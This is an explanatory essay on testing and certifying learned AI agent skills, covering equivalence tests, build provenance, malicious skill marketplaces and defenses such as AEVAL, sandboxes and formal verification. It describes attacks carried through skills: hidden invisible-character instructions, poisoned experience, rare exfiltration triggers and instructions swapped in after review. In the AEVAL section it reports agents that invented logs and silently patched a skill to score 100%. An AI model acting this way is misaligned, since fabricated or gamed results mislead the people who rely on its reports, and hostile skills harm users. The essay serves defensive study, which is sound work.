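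One difference between the two skills was an error in the text of one of them. Laboratory evidence can suggest that a variant is harmful if a certain ratio is above one threshold, or harmless if the ratio is below another. The skill that did worse on those questions used "greater than" for both. It had solved all 13 of its validation tasks, and a reviewing model had flagged the error in one candidate version but let it through in another. A buyer who looked only at the total of 78 would have no reason to prefer the skill without the error. Hua and colleagues found the error by examining individual failures. Chen, Zhang and colleagues report only average scores for their repeated runs, although their skills are short sequences of named operations that would be easy to compare.

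Zhou, Peng and colleagues compared learned skills with their starting skill by sorting the added rules by type of instruction and counting the agent's actions. Averaged over all sixteen skills, success was 0.1 points higher than with the starting skill, but the agents read about 16% more input. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the target model, a skill gained 37 rules on average, about half of which were instructions for the agent to check its work.

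The learned skills also changed how agents worked. On a benchmark of business workflows, the DeepSeek agent using the starting skill made 56% of its data changes in the same step as another change. With each learned skill, that figure was at most 0.3% because the agent made its changes one at a time. This is slower and costs more, but it prevents two changes from overwriting each other. A customer might care about either effect, but the success rate doesn't measure them.

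Skills that score alike under one set of conditions can also score differently under another. *SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) tested skills for using websites that agents had learned on one version of each site. On a changed version, skills from three learning methods, AWM, ASI and WALT, all succeeded on 41 to 42% of tasks. On the original version, ASI had led WALT by 54% to 47%. When pop-ups interrupted the agent on the changed version, WALT led ASI by 19% to 16%. These methods are different recipes, so two skills from one recipe may differ less, but a claim of equal performance still has to name the test conditions.

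### Testing for equivalence

An ordinary statistical test assumes that two skills perform equally and checks for evidence against that assumption. If there is none, the skills may be equal, or the test may have used too few tasks to detect a difference. Suppose the firm's skill solves 80% of tasks in the long run and the customer's solves 75%. With 280 tasks each, an ordinary test at the 5% level would miss that gap about 70% of the time. It would miss the gap more often with fewer tasks, so a seller who wanted to report "no significant difference" would have a reason to run as few as possible.

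An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the skills differ by at least a stated margin, and declares them equivalent only if the evidence rules that out:

1. Before testing, the parties agree on the margin, the smallest gap that would matter to a buyer. Here it is five percentage points.
2. They test both skills and compute the difference in success rates, d, and its standard error, SE, which measures how much d would vary by chance.
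3. They compute the 90% confidence interval, which runs from d − 1.645 × SE to d + 1.645 × SE.
4. They declare the skills equivalent only if the whole interval lies between −5 and +5 points.

The procedure amounts to two tests at the 5% level, one for whether the firm's skill is better by at least the margin and one for whether it is worse by at least that much. If the true gap is five points or more, the parties will wrongly declare equivalence at most about 5% of the time.

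They also want a good chance of passing when the skills really are equal, usually 80%. If both solve 80% of tasks, the number of tasks needed for each skill is

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 1,100

The 1.645 comes from the 5% error rate, and the 1.282 from the 80% chance of passing. If the firm's skill then solves 880 of 1,100 tasks and the customer's 869, the difference is 1.0 point with a standard error of 1.7. The interval runs from −1.8 to 3.8 points, so the skills pass. With the firm's 280 test tasks, the interval would extend about 5.6 points to each side of the difference, so the skills would fail even if their scores were the same.

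The formula assumes that the two skills' results are unrelated, as when each gets its own random tasks. If both attempt the same tasks, both tend to solve the easy ones and fail the hard ones, so chance differences between them are smaller. The number of tasks needed then depends on how often one skill succeeds where the other fails. If each skill solves 80% of tasks and their results are unrelated, this happens on 32% of tasks. In the comparison by Zhou, Peng and colleagues, ten learned skills and the starting skill had different outcomes on about 16% of the test tasks.

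| Margin | Tasks needed if the skills disagree on 32% | On 16% | On 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 270 | 140 | 70 |
| 5 points | 1,100 | 550 | 270 |
| 2.5 points | 4,400 | 2,200 | 1,100 |
| 1 point | 27,000 | 14,000 | 6,900 |

The tasks also have to be reasonably independent. Hua and colleagues used 87 test tasks, but 54 are variants of two original problems. When they allowed for this by resampling whole groups of related tasks, the 22-point gain in one Atria-Dawn run had a 95% interval from −10 to 55 points. A firm that turned 20 spreadsheets into 1,100 slightly different tasks would have the same problem.

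Learned skills need to be tested on fresh tasks, because training keeps whatever happened to score well on the selection tasks. The ten learned skills newly solved 12.5% of the selection tasks and newly failed 2.7%, compared with 8.9% and 6.9% of the test tasks.

In the Microsoft study, Zhou, Alqudah and colleagues call their machine-written descriptions "non-inferior" to hand-tuned ones because the average gap of 0.2 points is smaller than the variation between runs. They tested the hand-tuned descriptions only once and state no margin for non-inferiority. Their conclusion may well be right on average, but the calendar description written by one of their two methods scored 2.5 points lower than the hand-tuned one. Without a margin, a reader can't tell whether that counts as a failure.

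A five-point margin may also be more generous than it sounds. A skill whose success rate falls from 80% to 75% fails 25 tasks in 100 instead of 20, which is a quarter more failures.

Small gaps between versions can also add up. If files A and B have the same bytes, and so do B and C, then so do A and C, but similar performance doesn't carry over this way. Suppose a firm retrains its skill every month and compares each version only with the previous one. With enough test tasks, the skill could lose four points a month and still have a good chance of passing every time. The firm should compare every version with one fixed reference.

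### The recipe and the file

If the firm's skill and the customer's skill both pass, the customer has some evidence that a stranger can follow the recipe and get a skill about as good, but two skills are a small sample. A recipe that failed in 63% of runs would still produce three good runs in a row about one time in 20, and one that failed in 45% of runs would produce five in a row about as often. By the same one-in-20 standard, supporting a claim that at least 95% of runs turn out well would take 59 runs without a failure.

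Even 59 runs would not show that the firm's file came from the recipe. A matching rebuild is strong evidence of origin because files made in any other way almost never match. But if a skill copied from a competitor and reworded works as well as one made from the recipe, it passes an equivalence test just as often, so the customer cannot use a pass to determine where the skill came from.

In the comparison by Zhou, Peng and colleagues, most of the learned skills performed about as well as the handwritten starting skill, which anyone can download from a public repository. A seller could present that handwritten file as the product of 160 training attempts and stand a good chance of passing a test of average scores.

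A wrong starting text could go unnoticed in the same way. In another experiment, with GPT-6-Luna as the target model, SkillOpt started from only the words "Solve the task." The resulting skill succeeded on 43.3% of the business workflow tasks, compared with 42.8% for the skill trained from the full handwritten text.

The test does exclude some substitutes. On the spreadsheet tasks, GPT-5.5 scored almost 40 points lower with no skill than with SkillOpt's, and about eight points lower with the expert's handwritten skill. With a five-point margin and enough tasks, an empty file would certainly fail, and the expert's skill almost certainly would too. But the seller could improve the handwritten skill until it passed. A score is weaker evidence of a skill's origin when it is easier to reach by other means, and language models are making that easier.

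Comparing behavior in more detail would help a little. Checking whether changes to data were made one at a time would have distinguished all three learned skills from the starting skill on the business workflows. But it would not have shown which of the three methods produced a given skill, and a forger could get the same behavior by adding one sentence.

### Behavior too rare to test

Suppose someone adds a line to the firm's skill that makes the agent do something harmful on one input in 100,000. The chance of seeing this at least once in 1,000 random tests is 1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1%. A tester would need about 300,000 random inputs for a 95% chance of seeing it. Customers who ran the skill a million times would trigger the harmful behavior about ten times.

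Even if the behavior did appear among 1,000 tests, the skill would probably still pass. One failed task lowers the score by a tenth of a point, far less than the margin, so someone would have to examine that failure individually to notice the behavior. If the agent fills in the right cells but also sends a copy of the workbook to an outside address, a grader that checks only the cells will mark the task as solved, leaving no failure to examine. An attacker can also make the behavior depend on a particular supplier's name, which random test tasks may never contain.

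An exact replay would expose the added line, however rarely it affected the skill's behavior. A check that tolerates differences can miss it, much as a tolerance in checks of single training steps can hide a replaced update. A customer might still spot the line by reading a text skill, but not by inspecting an adapter's weights.

### The case for a stated tolerance

Many buyers care mainly about reliable performance. An accounting office that wants its spreadsheets filled in correctly has little reason to care which training run produced a rule. If the firm retrains the skill every month because the target model has changed, identical bytes would be useless to the office. It needs assurance that the new version works about as well as the old one, which an equivalence test is designed to provide.

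Drug regulators use this kind of test to decide whether a generic drug can replace the original, but they also require the generic to contain the same active ingredient and its maker to meet manufacturing standards that inspectors can check. The equivalence test covers the remaining differences. For a skill, a signed build record or a checked transcript could serve as the inspection.

Retraining can even reveal that the firm published the best of 20 runs, which a signed record can't show. Suppose the skills' true success rates vary with a standard deviation of two points. The best of 20 would on average be 3.7 points better than a typical one, so customers who repeated the training would usually get worse skills than the one they bought. With enough runs and tasks, they could show that the published skill was not typical of its recipe.

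A stated tolerance is also better than what most buyers have now, a single score with no indication of how much it varies. The firm could claim, for example, that ten runs of its recipe, all reported, produced skills within five points of a fixed reference skill on 1,100 independent spreadsheet tasks, with a named target model and harness. Someone else could repeat that test and prove the firm wrong. The claim should also cover the cost of using the skill, since two skills with the same success rate can differ in how much input the agent reads. And it should apply the word "reproducible" to the recipe, because a buyer who sees that word on a skill will probably assume that someone has traced the file itself.

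## Does a true record of origin show that a skill is safe to use?

A build record can show an accounting office where its spreadsheet skill came from, but not whether an agent can safely use it on real accounts. The SLSA specification doesn't cover code quality, so a record doesn't show whether developers followed secure coding practices. It also doesn't cover organizations that intentionally produce malicious software. SLSA's example is SpySheriff, malware that its producer offered as protection against spyware. An accurate build record would have shown only that a copy of SpySheriff came from that producer.

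Honest producers can also end up with accurate records for harmful files. In May 2026, attackers got their code into the release process of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, and published 84 malicious package files. The files carried valid attestations that named the right repository, build platform and release procedure. The SANS Internet Storm Center called this the first documented attack on npm, the main JavaScript registry, to ship malware with valid SLSA Level 3 provenance. SLSA (2026) agreed that the signatures were valid but said the platform had never met Level 3, whose isolation between builds would have blocked the attack. SLSA also accepts that a record shows what ran, not whether the producer meant to run it.

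### Why the gap is wider for learned skills

For an ordinary program, a record of origin is more useful once somebody has reviewed the source, because the source largely determines what the program does. If reviewers find nothing in the source that connects to the internet, a faithful build won't connect either. The build record links the program to that source, so the review, in SLSA's words, "can be assumed to still apply to the binary".

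Reviewing a training recipe is a much weaker check on the skill it produces. The tasks, prompts and training code determine how the firm searches for rules, but not which rules it finds. Two runs of the same reviewed recipe may produce skills that differ on whether to add up hidden rows. Even when a rule has a clear cause, a reviewer can fail to foresee it. Few people who read Yang and colleagues' training code would have guessed that its grader would lead to a skill that writes fixed numbers instead of formulas.

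The experience a skill is learned from can also be harmful. *SkillJack* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) and *When Experience Becomes Instruction* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that harmful records of past work can turn into lasting skills through an agent's normal learning. A build record for such a skill could still be accurate in every field and show a correct process.

### How common malicious skills are

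According to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026), the security company ESET analyzed about 900,000 skills. It flagged around 25,000 as suspicious and more than 3,000, or one in 300, as malicious. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined a random sample of 17,022 skills from one marketplace. It confirmed 83 as malicious, or about one in 205, and found another 437 that exposed passwords or access keys through carelessness. The study looked only for leaked credentials, so it would have missed other kinds of harm.

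A few publishers can do much of the damage. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* describes a campaign in early 2026 in which 12 accounts published at least 1,184 malicious skills on one marketplace, 677 of them from a single account. The number of malicious skills is a poor guide to the number of victims, since the July 2026 campaign reached more than 1.7 million installations. Any of these publishers could have attached an accurate build record, because a build platform packages a malicious folder as faithfully as a harmless one.

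### Reading the finished file

A customer can examine the finished file regardless of how it was made. The firm's text skill is about 900 tokens long, so an accounting office employee can read it in a few minutes. An instruction to send workbooks to an outside address would stand out, even if it rarely applied.

But the employee has to see everything the model receives. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) draws on an analysis of 35,878 skills. Li and colleagues describe how instructions were hidden in a related format, the instruction files that coding assistants read. Researchers wrote the instructions in invisible characters that the model could process but a person could not see. The office should therefore use a program that flags such characters before anyone starts reading.

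A skill's name and description need as careful a review as its instructions, because the agent loads them at startup even if it never uses the skill. Scripts need a separate review, because an agent that runs a script usually receives only the output and can't detect what else the script did.

Reading is less likely to catch mistakes that resemble good advice, such as the incorrect threshold rule that a reviewing model let through in Hua and colleagues' medical skills. Reading doesn't help with an adapter, so the office has to rely on tests and on limits to what the agent may do.

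### Testing one exact file

Anand, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AEVAL*, describe a pipeline from NVIDIA that tests a skill automatically whenever a developer changes it. A file stored with the skill lists the test cases, each with a request, an expected result and the credentials the agent will need. The pipeline has five phases:

1. **Examine.** The program looks at the skill and its test cases.
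2. **Install.** It puts the skill into a clean session.
3. **Use.** An agent carries out the request. It may correct errors along the way, but it must not invent outputs. In earlier versions without this ban, agents that could not reach a GPU cluster made up the training logs and then graded them as passing.
4. **Evaluate.** A separate agent, which cannot change the skill or the outputs, compares the log and the output files with a list of assertions, statements that should be true if the skill works. The assertions come from the skill's instructions and the expected result, and someone or something has to write them before any output exists. An assertion fails if it became true only because the first agent repaired something.
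5. **Suggest.** The program proposes fixes, each tied to a failed assertion or a logged repair.

The rule about repairs is important for a certificate because agents tend to fix what is broken and carry on. One agent found that a configuration entry was missing, patched the skill without reporting it, ran it again and scored it 100%. A certificate based on that score would have been wrong, because the file that passed had a different digest from the file users would install.

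Anand and colleagues also tested a skill whose instructions misnamed three commands. An ordinary test would have scored it at 100%, because the agent corrected a name and finished the job. AEVAL logged three errors on the first attempt and marked as failed the assertion that the names worked without modification.

The results of this testing vary, although the paper calls it deterministic. In two runs of the same workflow with a GPT-family agent, the skill passed 9 of 12 assertions and then 7 of 10. Each run generated its own list of assertions, so the scores are hard to compare. The ban on invented outputs is only an instruction, which an agent could disobey. Most of the evidence for the method is individual cases.

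A tester who wants to sign a result should write the assertions once and fix them with a digest. The signed attestation can then include the skill's digest, the tests' digest, the model, the harness, the date and the outcome of each assertion. It should also include the agent's results without the skill, because a strong model can do well even when the skill is useless. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026) describes such a comparison, in which any other installed skills stay the same.

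### Limiting what the agent can do

A test is likely to miss behavior that appears once in 100,000 uses, but a limit on permissions applies to every use. If the agent has no network access, it can't send a workbook to an outside address, whatever instructions the skill contains.

The Agent Skills standard has an optional field in which an author lists the tools a skill may use, but the standard does not require a harness to enforce it. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, applies the field when it authorizes tools, while Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, does not read it. The same file, with the same digest, can therefore be restricted in Claude Code and unrestricted in an agent built with the SDK. A certificate that mentions permissions has to name the harness that enforces them.

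Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, sets out a way to prove that a skill stays within its declared capabilities, such as reading files or connecting to the internet. The proof treats the model as an adversary that may attempt anything, so nobody has to work out how the model will interpret the skill's text. It has three parts:

- **Scripts.** A program works out, without running the scripts, every capability they could possibly use. Where it is unsure, it overestimates. If a script can create and run new code, the program assumes that the script could do anything.
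- **Tool calls.** The harness sends every tool call through one gate, which rejects calls that need an undeclared capability. A type checker, a program that finds certain errors in code before it runs, confirms that the gate has no exceptions.
- **Sequences of calls.** A solver searches all sequences up to a set length for one that changes something without a matching approved entry in the log.

If all three succeed, neither the scripts nor the model's tool calls can use an undeclared capability. This assumes that the script analysis never misses an effect, that no tool call can bypass the gate, and that the harness keeps checking its log in longer sessions.

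Some harm remains possible even then. The agent could reveal a confidential figure in an ordinary reply, which needs no capability, or somebody could trick an employee into approving a harmful action. A skill with permission to write files can also write the wrong totals.

The firm would ship the results of the three checks in a signed bundle, and the customer's harness would rerun the checks before accepting the skill at the highest level. The customer then wouldn't have to trust the firm's results, much as with a rebuilt program. This works for a learned skill because the checks run on the finished file and don't require repeating the training.

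Metere's released software falls short of the theory. The proof depends on detecting every effect, but the software scans scripts for known patterns and could miss an effect that matches none of them. It also tries every sequence of calls in turn. With ten capabilities, there are already about 214 million sequences of eight calls, and Metere puts the usual interval between log checks at about 100 calls.

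The spreadsheet skill probably couldn't be given this proof anyway, because the agent writes and runs new code for each task. Metere advises against seeking the highest level for skills that need to run arbitrary code. For the accounting office, a sandbox without network access is a more practical protection. It would also work for the adapter, because it blocks connections whether a sentence or a set of weights led the model to request them.

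### When a certificate stops applying

A skill that helps one model can hurt another, as Jin and colleagues found when they gave a small model's skill to a stronger one. Safety can also vary by model, and Li and colleagues note that models react differently to identical attacks through skills. A certificate for behavior should therefore name both the skill and the model, and lapse when either changes. It should also name the harness, because Anand and colleagues found problems that appeared only with particular harnesses.

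For an open-weight model, a change in the digest of the weights shows that the certificate has lapsed. A hosted model can change under the same name, so its certificate needs an expiry date, and somebody has to repeat the tests regularly. Repeating them seems practical, since the AEVAL runs that Anand and colleagues timed took 29 to 67 minutes each.

A digest also covers only the files in the skill's folder, so it stays the same when a web page those files point to changes. Constantin (2026) reports in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* that the security firm AIR built a harmless fake skill and got it past scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA. By AIR's count, the skill reached 26,000 agents. According to Li and colleagues, its files directed agents to an outside web page, which AIR used to deliver new instructions after the skill had passed review.

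AIR also scanned 142,836 published skills and found that 17,822, or about 12%, refer to outside instructions that somebody could change later. Users had installed those skills 6.7 million times. ESET's *Security in AI agent platforms* reports that fewer than 1% of skills actively seek new instructions from unverified sources. The two companies probably counted different things, since a skill can link to a page without telling the agent to look there for instructions.

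Software packages cause the same problem. If a script asks for a package without naming a version, it may install one that an attacker published after the review. The firm can avoid this by naming exact versions with their digests, and it can copy any web page the skill needs into the folder. A skill that searches the news can't rely on saved copies. Its certificate should list the outside sources the skill uses and state that the tests did not cover what those sources may contain later.

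### What a record of origin is still good for

After the TanStack attack, the SANS Internet Storm Center concluded that "has provenance" no longer means "not malicious". That is correct, but provenance still has some use.

One use of the record is to check that the skill that runs is the one somebody tested. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, the attackers in the July campaign copied existing skills and added malicious code later. Li and colleagues explain that a user's approval applies to a skill's identity rather than a particular version, so a changed skill inherits the approval. If the harness compared the skill's digest with that of the tested version each time, it could refuse the changed file. The office would then have to approve every update, which is inconvenient, but it could use the build record to check that an update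 came from the firm's own repository. According to SLSA, an impostor cannot produce such a record without control of that repository.

Records of inputs also help when one of those inputs turns out to be bad. Suppose the firm learns that one of its 80 training workbooks came from an attacker. It can trace the damage as follows:

1. Search the file lists of its task sets for the workbook's digest.
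2. Search the build records for every skill trained on those sets.
3. Search again for skills that list any of those skills as an input, for example because an agent merged two of them.
4. Repeat the third step until no new skills appear.

The result is a list of suspects, because the workbook may not have affected every skill on it. The transcripts can help narrow the list by showing which rollouts led to which edits. Without records, the firm would have to suspect everything it trained since it acquired the workbook. Deleting the workbook would not be enough. Ying and colleagues found that most of the attacks they studied still worked after they deleted the original records.

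The firm then has to recall the affected skills, which the current system handles poorly. In the July campaign, the hosting platforms removed the malicious skill within 12 hours of learning about it, but copies survived in other repositories and on users' machines. Li and colleagues point out that the standard has no way to withdraw an installed skill. In the study by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, developers had removed exposed credentials from 107 repositories, but the credentials survived in more than 50 independent copies. One malicious payload had spread to 330 files in 70 repositories under 15 skill names.

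A recall by name would miss many of those copies. A harness could check each skill against a public list of recalled digests before loading it, which would catch every exact copy. Altered copies would still load unless the harness also refused skills without a valid record. Removing a skill may not undo all the harm, because some malicious skills write instructions into files that the agent reads in every later session.

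A learned skill is also harder to fix than an ordinary program. A developer can fix one line of a program and leave the rest alone. But if the firm retrains its skill without the bad workbook, other rules will change too, and the office will have to test the new file from the beginning. If the skill is text, the firm could change less by deleting the harmful rule by hand, as long as the new record shows the edit.

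Finally, a signed record makes the signer answerable for its contents. Li and colleagues note that no marketplace ties a skill to a verified identity, so nobody could have distinguished the 12 accounts in the early 2026 campaign from honest newcomers. A firm that signs under its own name cannot easily deny later which tasks and models it declared. If the spreadsheet skill harms a customer, an investigator can compare that declaration with the archived transcript. A false entry would be evidence against the firm, while an accurate one might show that the harm came from a workbook the firm had bought in good faith.
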